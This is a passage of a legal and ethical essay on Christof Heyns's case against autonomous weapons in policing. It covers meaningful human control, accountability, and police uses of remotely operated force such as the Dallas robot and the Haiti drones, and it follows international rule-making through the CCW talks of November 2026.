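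The argument about accountability is less conclusive than the one about dignity, because legislators can change the rules on liability. They could close much of the gap for compensation. A fair basis for criminal punishment would be harder to create, because punishment normally requires that someone knew, or should have known, what would happen.

### What makes human control meaningful

Heyns believed that machine autonomy could enhance human autonomy. Suppose that an officer aims an electric shock device at a man with a knife, and the device withholds the shot when a child runs between them. The device has made its own decision, but it has helped the officer act as intended.

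Heyns also held officers with better technology to a higher standard of responsibility. An officer with an ordinary weapon might have an excuse for hitting the child that an officer with the better device would not have. Heyns later compared this to medicine, where the law expects more skill from a specialist than from a general practitioner.

Heyns defined fully autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful human control, so the ban he called for does not rule out any particular weapon until someone explains what such control is. A government could accept the ban and still use a robot that selects and shoots suspects by itself, on the grounds that an officer had switched it on. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) similarly argued, about the UN talks, that nobody could confidently judge a ban without clearer notions of control and autonomy.

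One of the tests that Heyns proposed in 2017 does not solve this problem. He suggested asking whether people have enough control over the release of force for effective accountability, but he also held that people can be accountable only for what they control. A court deciding whether it could fairly blame an officer would have to ask whether the officer had enough control, and to apply this test it would first have to decide whether it could fairly blame the officer.

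Heyns's other criteria are more useful because a court could check them separately. The weapon must remain a tool that complements human decisions rather than replacing them, and how close the human decision is to the use of force in time and space matters greatly. He gave the example of a weapon that enters a building to kill one enemy commander and spares the civilians inside. He thought people could have meaningful control over it because a human had identified the target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after its release. A police robot that searched a city for days for anyone who looked dangerous would meet none of these three conditions.

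Heyns accepted that it could be enough for people to program the weapon and be able to override it, provided that they had time to do so in practice. He did not require them to have full control, or even more control than the machine. In *Autonomous Use of Force*, a later chapter on war and law enforcement, Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021) noted the "phenomenal speed" of machine decisions, which makes it harder to ensure that people have time to override the weapon.

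This concession is hard to reconcile with Heyns's complaint that programmers decide on force in advance, based on hypotheticals. If programming cannot take account of the actual case, the person with the override has to do so. A police drone might, for example, pick out stone-throwers in a crowd and give each an electric shock after two seconds unless a supervisor stops it. Two seconds is too short to judge the case. With thirty seconds, the supervisor could look at the person, but might still let the shock go ahead out of habit. Heyns had warned in his ICRC paper of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to computers. Requiring the supervisor to approve each shock would be a better safeguard, but the drone would then be close to a remote-controlled weapon.

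Shany and Shereshevsky also support meaningful human control, but they define it more narrowly than Heyns, as an operator's ability to intervene in the decision while the weapon is engaging its target. They do not count what people do beforehand. The weapon that Heyns imagined inside the building would fail their test if nobody could call it back, although Heyns thought it might pass his.

In 2014 Heyns had predicted that states would dispute the meaning of the term and that a gray area would remain. For that area, he recommended practical restrictions, such as limiting where and how long police may use a weapon, and training and licensing operators. He also suggested that states might need a domestic version of the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons of war.

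A weapon that passes these tests might still be too dangerous to permit. Heyns pointed out that someone could conceivably use an anti-personnel landmine lawfully, but that the risk of abuse justified banning the whole category. The same concern applies to a robot bought for hostage rescues, because police could later send it on routine patrols.

### If machines harmed fewer people

A ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths if the weapons became more accurate than people. Heyns addressed this objection in 2017, after dividing the debate into two questions. One of them, "Can they do it?", was whether machines can select targets at least as well as people. He did not demand perfection, since people make many mistakes. He proposed a comparison modeled on the Turing test, in which experts would look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a person or a machine had chosen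 the targets. Machines would pass if they consistently matched or surpassed people. Heyns still wanted to examine machines more closely than the average soldier, partly because soldiers are often judged by fellow soldiers, who tend to be lenient.

The question "Should they do it?" is whether machines ought to have power over life and death even if they perform well enough. Heyns answered no, and therefore opposed full autonomy regardless of the results. People with only practical objections to the weapons would accept them if the results were good enough.

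Both questions apply to policing, but the comparison would be harder to make. Good policing often means nobody gets hurt, so experts would have to examine confrontations resolved by talking as well as shootings. A machine that shot only dangerous people would still do worse than officers who had persuaded most of them to surrender.

Heyns answered the objection mainly by arguing that societies do not always choose the safest option. Human rights law prohibits torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might expose a terrorist plot. But the comparison with torture is imperfect. A torturer wrongs one person to help others, whereas a more accurate police machine would spare people whom officers would have shot by mistake. Heyns has to show that using the machine wrongs the people it correctly targets so seriously that the state should accept those mistaken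 killings by officers.

He denied that the choice was this simple, because the machine would still make some mistakes and perhaps nobody would answer for them. He also maintained that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary in itself. In the August 2014 report he had warned against "a crude utilitarian approach" that always prefers whatever saves the most lives on balance. But he argued in the same report that governments cannot prevent unlawful deaths without reliable statistics, so he could hardly treat the number of deaths as irrelevant.

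A more practical answer is to compare the machine with officers who control similar technology. Heyns thought that states might even have a duty to use accurate weapons that officers control. At the ICRC meeting, some participants argued that remote-controlled weapons could have many of the same advantages. The philosopher Peter Asaro added that supporters of autonomous weapons must show that the benefits are likely, not just possible, given the risks of hacking and unintended attacks. Under this comparison, a ban would lead to more deaths only where human involvement itself does harm, for example because a person is too slow or too frightened.

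Like Brehm, Saxon (2016) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that a machine does not need to kill in self-defense, so it could wait unless the suspect was about to harm someone nearby. He did not think the machines of 2016 could make the necessary judgments, but he argued that human rights law should require the police to use an autonomous weapon if it could reduce the need for lethal force.

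Saxon still opposed leaving complex decisions about values to machines, mainly because of the effect on officers. People develop moral judgment by making difficult decisions, including decisions not to use force. Saxon argued that officers who leave these decisions to software lose part of their dignity and their freedom of thought, a right that states may not suspend even in an emergency. He considered an aircraft's autopilot different because it follows mechanical rules that normally require little thought. He answered the objection that officers can resign by arguing that society as a whole would still lose the ability to reason about force.

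The appeal to freedom of thought is strained, because officers could still think whatever they liked about a robot's decisions. Saxon accepted that the weapons do not restrict thought in the way a repressive law does. The loss of judgment is a more serious concern, since people who never make such decisions will probably be bad at supervising machines that do. But preserving officers' judgment would be a poor reason to give the family of someone whom a frightened officer had shot. Saxon proposed designing systems in which people and machines depend on each other, and letting legislators decide how to balance speed against human judgment.

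Shany and Shereshevsky also assume that machines may come to follow the law better than people, but they accept that other considerations could override the need for human control if autonomous weapons performed dramatically better and greatly reduced suffering. Heyns did not make this exception in 2017. If it also applies to policing, the case for a ban depends partly on how well the machines perform, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that this makes a sweeping prohibition harder to defend.

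## Police practice and international rules, 2016-2026

In July 2016 police in Dallas used a robot to kill a man, the first time American police are known to have done so deliberately. Micah Johnson had shot dead five officers at a march against police violence and then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to Johnson and set off the charge.

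The robot was not an AWS, because it did not select its target. Police chief David Brown approved the plan, officers steered the robot by remote control, and a person detonated the explosive, so it was clear who had to answer for the death. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

It is harder to say whether the killing was necessary. The fact that a person made the decision in Dallas does not settle whether it was right. Johnson had threatened to kill more officers, so the police could argue that they killed him to save others, as the protect life principle requires. Brown said that the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger. But Heyns's test was whether the threat was seconds away, and officers who are out of the line of fire can often wait. A robot that can carry a bomb to a cornered gunman can also carry a phone or tear gas.

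### Weapons that people still control

San Francisco considered making the Dallas tactic official policy. A California law requires local governments to approve their police's military-style equipment. When the city's Board of Supervisors reviewed the policy in 2022, one supervisor proposed a sentence barring police from using robots to apply force against anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed them to use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was adequate. On 29 November the board approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding that only a few senior officers could authorize such use. The department said it had no armed robots and did not plan to fit any with guns, but might use robots to deliver explosives.

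After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, prohibiting deadly force by robots for the time being and sending the question back to a committee. Both the policy and the ban concerned robots under human control, so San Francisco briefly rejected a type of weapon that Heyns might have accepted.

The American company Axon, which makes Taser electric shock weapons, announced plans in June 2022 for a less lethal drone that could shock an attacker. A human operator would have decided when to fire. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made the announcement days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's ethics board had recently voted against a more limited trial with police, and nine of its members resigned over the announcement. Axon paused the project.

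The idea of a school drone returned in 2025, when Florida funded a trial of drones from the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel. Pilots in a remote control room are meant to fly the drones at a gunman and distract or disable the person with pepper projectiles or by ramming. As in Axon's plan, a person decides to use force. A drone that arrives within seconds may save lives that officers would reach too late, which is a better reason for using force from a distance than the officers' own safety. The pilot would still have to tell the attacker from a teacher or a plainclothes officer through a camera, in a building full of frightened people.

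Elsewhere, security forces have used such weapons on people. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to protesting farmers in 2024. In both cases the operators chose where to release the gas. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the occupied West Bank, including one at a checkpoint in Hebron. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track a target, and a soldier in a nearby post chooses whom to fire at. These turrets come closer to autonomy than the Dallas robot did, because a software update could automate more of the soldier's task without visibly changing the weapon.

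The most lethal recent example is in Haiti, where a government task force began using small explosive drones against gangs in 2025. Human operators steer the drones and decide when to strike. Even so, a strike in the Cité Soleil district of Port-au-Prince killed several children in September 2025, and the following month the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that most of the strikes were probably unlawful under human rights law.

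Christian Enemark's *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021) focuses on risk and perception when a "tele-present" officer operates an armed drone. Like an autonomous weapon, this officer does not need to kill in self-defense. But the officer sees only what the camera shows, may be unable to hear a plea, and can offer little help to an injured person. These are reasons to restrict remote force to emergencies in which officers cannot safely get close. They also count against autonomous weapons, since removing the operator would not improve the camera's view or bring help closer.

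None of these systems selects and attacks people by itself. Heyns's prediction of a market for unmanned police weapons has proved more accurate than his 2014 expectation that autonomous ones would arrive soon. The rules, by contrast, have dealt with autonomy from the start.

### What the human rights bodies decided

In February 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly, published a joint report on how states should manage assemblies. They wrote that law enforcement officials using advanced technology must remain "personally in control" of the actual release of force. They recommended that states prohibit AWS that require no meaningful human control, and use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution. The Hebron turret would meet the requirement for human control as long as a soldier picks each target, but a commander would still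 have to explain why the soldier could not stand at the checkpoint and talk to people.

The Human Rights Committee has more authority than special rapporteurs because it oversees a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its general comments explain what the treaty requires. These comments are not binding, but courts and governments often rely on them.

The Committee addressed AWS in General Comment 36 on the right to life, adopted in October 2018. Yuval Shany, a Committee member who later co-wrote *Programmed to Obey*, helped lead the drafting. The Committee thought that AWS "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raised difficult legal and ethical questions. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it concluded that states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established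 that their use conforms with the right to life.

The Committee's position covers policing but is weaker than Heyns's. It put the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, and left open whether a state could meet it. Heyns believed that dignity always requires a human decision, in which case no test result could meet that burden. The Committee did not say whether dignity requires this.

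The Human Rights Committee took a firmer position in General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly, which it adopted in July 2020. Heyns, by then a member, was the rapporteur responsible for preparing the draft. The Committee stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if these can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. It did not make this rule depend on how well the weapon performs.

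This rule matches part of what Heyns had argued in 2016, and his role in drafting it is documented. But the whole Committee amended and adopted the text, and his role does not show that the article led to the rule. The rule is also narrower than the article's thesis. It applies to assemblies, so it does not cover a robot that patrols a border or enters a suspect's house. It also refers to lethal force, a limit that Heyns had rejected in 2014. An autonomous drone that pepper-sprayed demonstrators would have to satisfy the Committee's general rules on force, but this prohibition would not clearly cover it.

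### A treaty that would cover the police

In April 2025 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons that would apply in all circumstances, including peacetime policing. *A Hazard to Human Rights* updates their 2014 study and adds concerns about peaceful assembly, privacy and discrimination. They point out that a government could deter people from protesting merely by threatening to deploy the weapons. This could happen even if the weapons could tell peaceful protesters from violent ones.

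They also point out that a machine could create the danger it is meant to assess. Someone facing an armed robot may not know how to behave and may show fear or anxiety. If the robot classifies those signs as a threat, it may use force that would have been unnecessary had an officer been there instead. Better sensors would not entirely solve this, because the person is reacting to the machine itself.

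Human Rights Watch proposes three main obligations:

- States would have to maintain meaningful human control over every use of force. The phrase "use of force" is deliberate, since it applies to a police operation as well as to an attack in war.
- States would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and also those that target people.
- For all other autonomous weapons, states would adopt rules to preserve human control, such as limits on where and how long a weapon operates and on what it may target.

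The ban on targeting people goes further than Heyns did. He thought people could keep meaningful control over some of these weapons, such as one sent into a building after an enemy commander. Human Rights Watch objects to "digital dehumanization", in which a machine recognizes people by signs such as weight, heat or sound. Its ban would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could ask what a weapon is designed to hit without deciding how much control is enough. But it would also prohibit the closely supervised machine that Heyns imagined firing at a hostage-taker, even if no human sniper could save the hostage.

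Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries that support negotiating a treaty on AWS, though not necessarily one that covers the police. It acknowledges that the CCW talks have concentrated on armed conflict, and it wants negotiations in a forum that can decide by vote. It credits Heyns with first raising the alarm, citing his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council rather than the 2016 article.

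### The arms talks up to November 2026

The CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) two years after their first meeting on the subject. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Their mandate required the experts to work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", which concerns weapons of war.

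The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes a lethal AWS in largely the same way as the definition that Heyns adopted in 2013. A system still fits this description if someone uses it to injure rather than kill. The word "lethal" therefore no longer excludes many systems, and a police robot that chose people to shock would be covered.

However, the rules that follow were not written for the police. They prohibit attacks on civilians and require distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, all as understood in the law of armed conflict. They advise states to restrict AWS to "military objects", which a police force would have no reason to target. The draft does call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance with international law in general, and for legal reviews against the same standard. Those phrases could cover human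 rights law, but the GGE on LAWS mentioned neither human rights law nor policing in the text. An opening phrase that would have limited the description to the CCW's scope was still in brackets.

The number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the experts' session in March 2026, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a peace organization that follows the talks. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

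Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. He described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. This wording need not exclude human rights law in war, but it does not protect someone the police confront in peacetime. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

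On the experts' last day, according to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. A system counts if it chooses its own targets within a category, but apparently not if the people planning the attack have already determined the specific group. At a demonstration, a drone that looks for "stone-throwers" would therefore count, while one that officers send after three people they have identified probably would not. Heyns's criteria for meaningful human control would support a similar distinction, although he would also have asked how soon after the officers' decision the drone used force.

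The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reports that states have two years to suggest regulations, which could be optional.

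Participants judged this result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible. Experts had been formulating elements of an instrument since 2024, and states have now agreed to work on an accord, but those states may still produce nothing a court could enforce.

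### Why policing remains outside

The General Assembly can consider more than the law of armed conflict. In May 2025 it held informal consultations on AWS in New York, where states could raise human rights and other issues that fit poorly into the CCW. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons, alongside the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. This confirms that police who use an AWS must respect human rights, but the resolution is not a treaty and does not itself prohibit any weapon. Russia and the United States voted against it.

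The November mandate keeps the drafting in the CCW, which excludes riots and other internal disturbances. But when the member states extended the treaty to civil wars in 2001, they also allowed later protocols to have a different scope. They could therefore write a protocol on AWS that covers law enforcement, if they all agreed.

There is little sign that they will. The states that resist broader rules have objected to new law, or to any forum other than the CCW, and have mostly not argued that police should be free to use AWS. Either objection leaves the police out. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that discussing AWS in other forums would be counterproductive. The United Kingdom welcomed the experts' report but considered the CCW uniquely suited to the subject because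 it grounds the discussion in the law of armed conflict. The United States had made a similar argument about the relevant law in 2014, and in November 2026 it opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler notes.

Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. These states have a reasonable point about expertise, since the CCW brings together military lawyers and engineers who understand the weapons. But those specialists are not necessarily the best people to write rules for arresting a suspect or policing a strike.

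Even a strong treaty, if it applied only in armed conflict, would not govern a robot that guards a border in peacetime, breaks up a protest or searches for a fugitive. Existing law already has different rules for some weapons in war and in policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control, and many police forces use expanding bullets, which a declaration of 1899 prohibits in wars between its parties. Such differences can have good reasons. An expanding bullet, for example, is less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. But Heyns thought the case for prohibiting AWS was stronger in policing than in war, so a treaty limited to war would prioritize the wrong setting.

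The gap would also affect which weapons states can have. Under the December 2025 draft, states would refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. A sentry gun that could lawfully fire at enemy soldiers on a battlefield without civilians would be allowed, and the draft would not stop the army from lending it to the border police.

A treaty's coverage would also sometimes depend on a disputed label. Haiti's government could describe its campaign against the gangs as an armed conflict or as law enforcement. If its drones became autonomous, a treaty limited to war would protect residents of Cité Soleil only if the campaign were labeled an armed conflict, and that label would also expose gang members to the looser rules on killing in war. If the campaign were labeled law enforcement, human rights law would still apply, as it does now, but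 residents might have to rely on a court to rule, after a death, on whether a machine could ever lawfully make the choice to kill.
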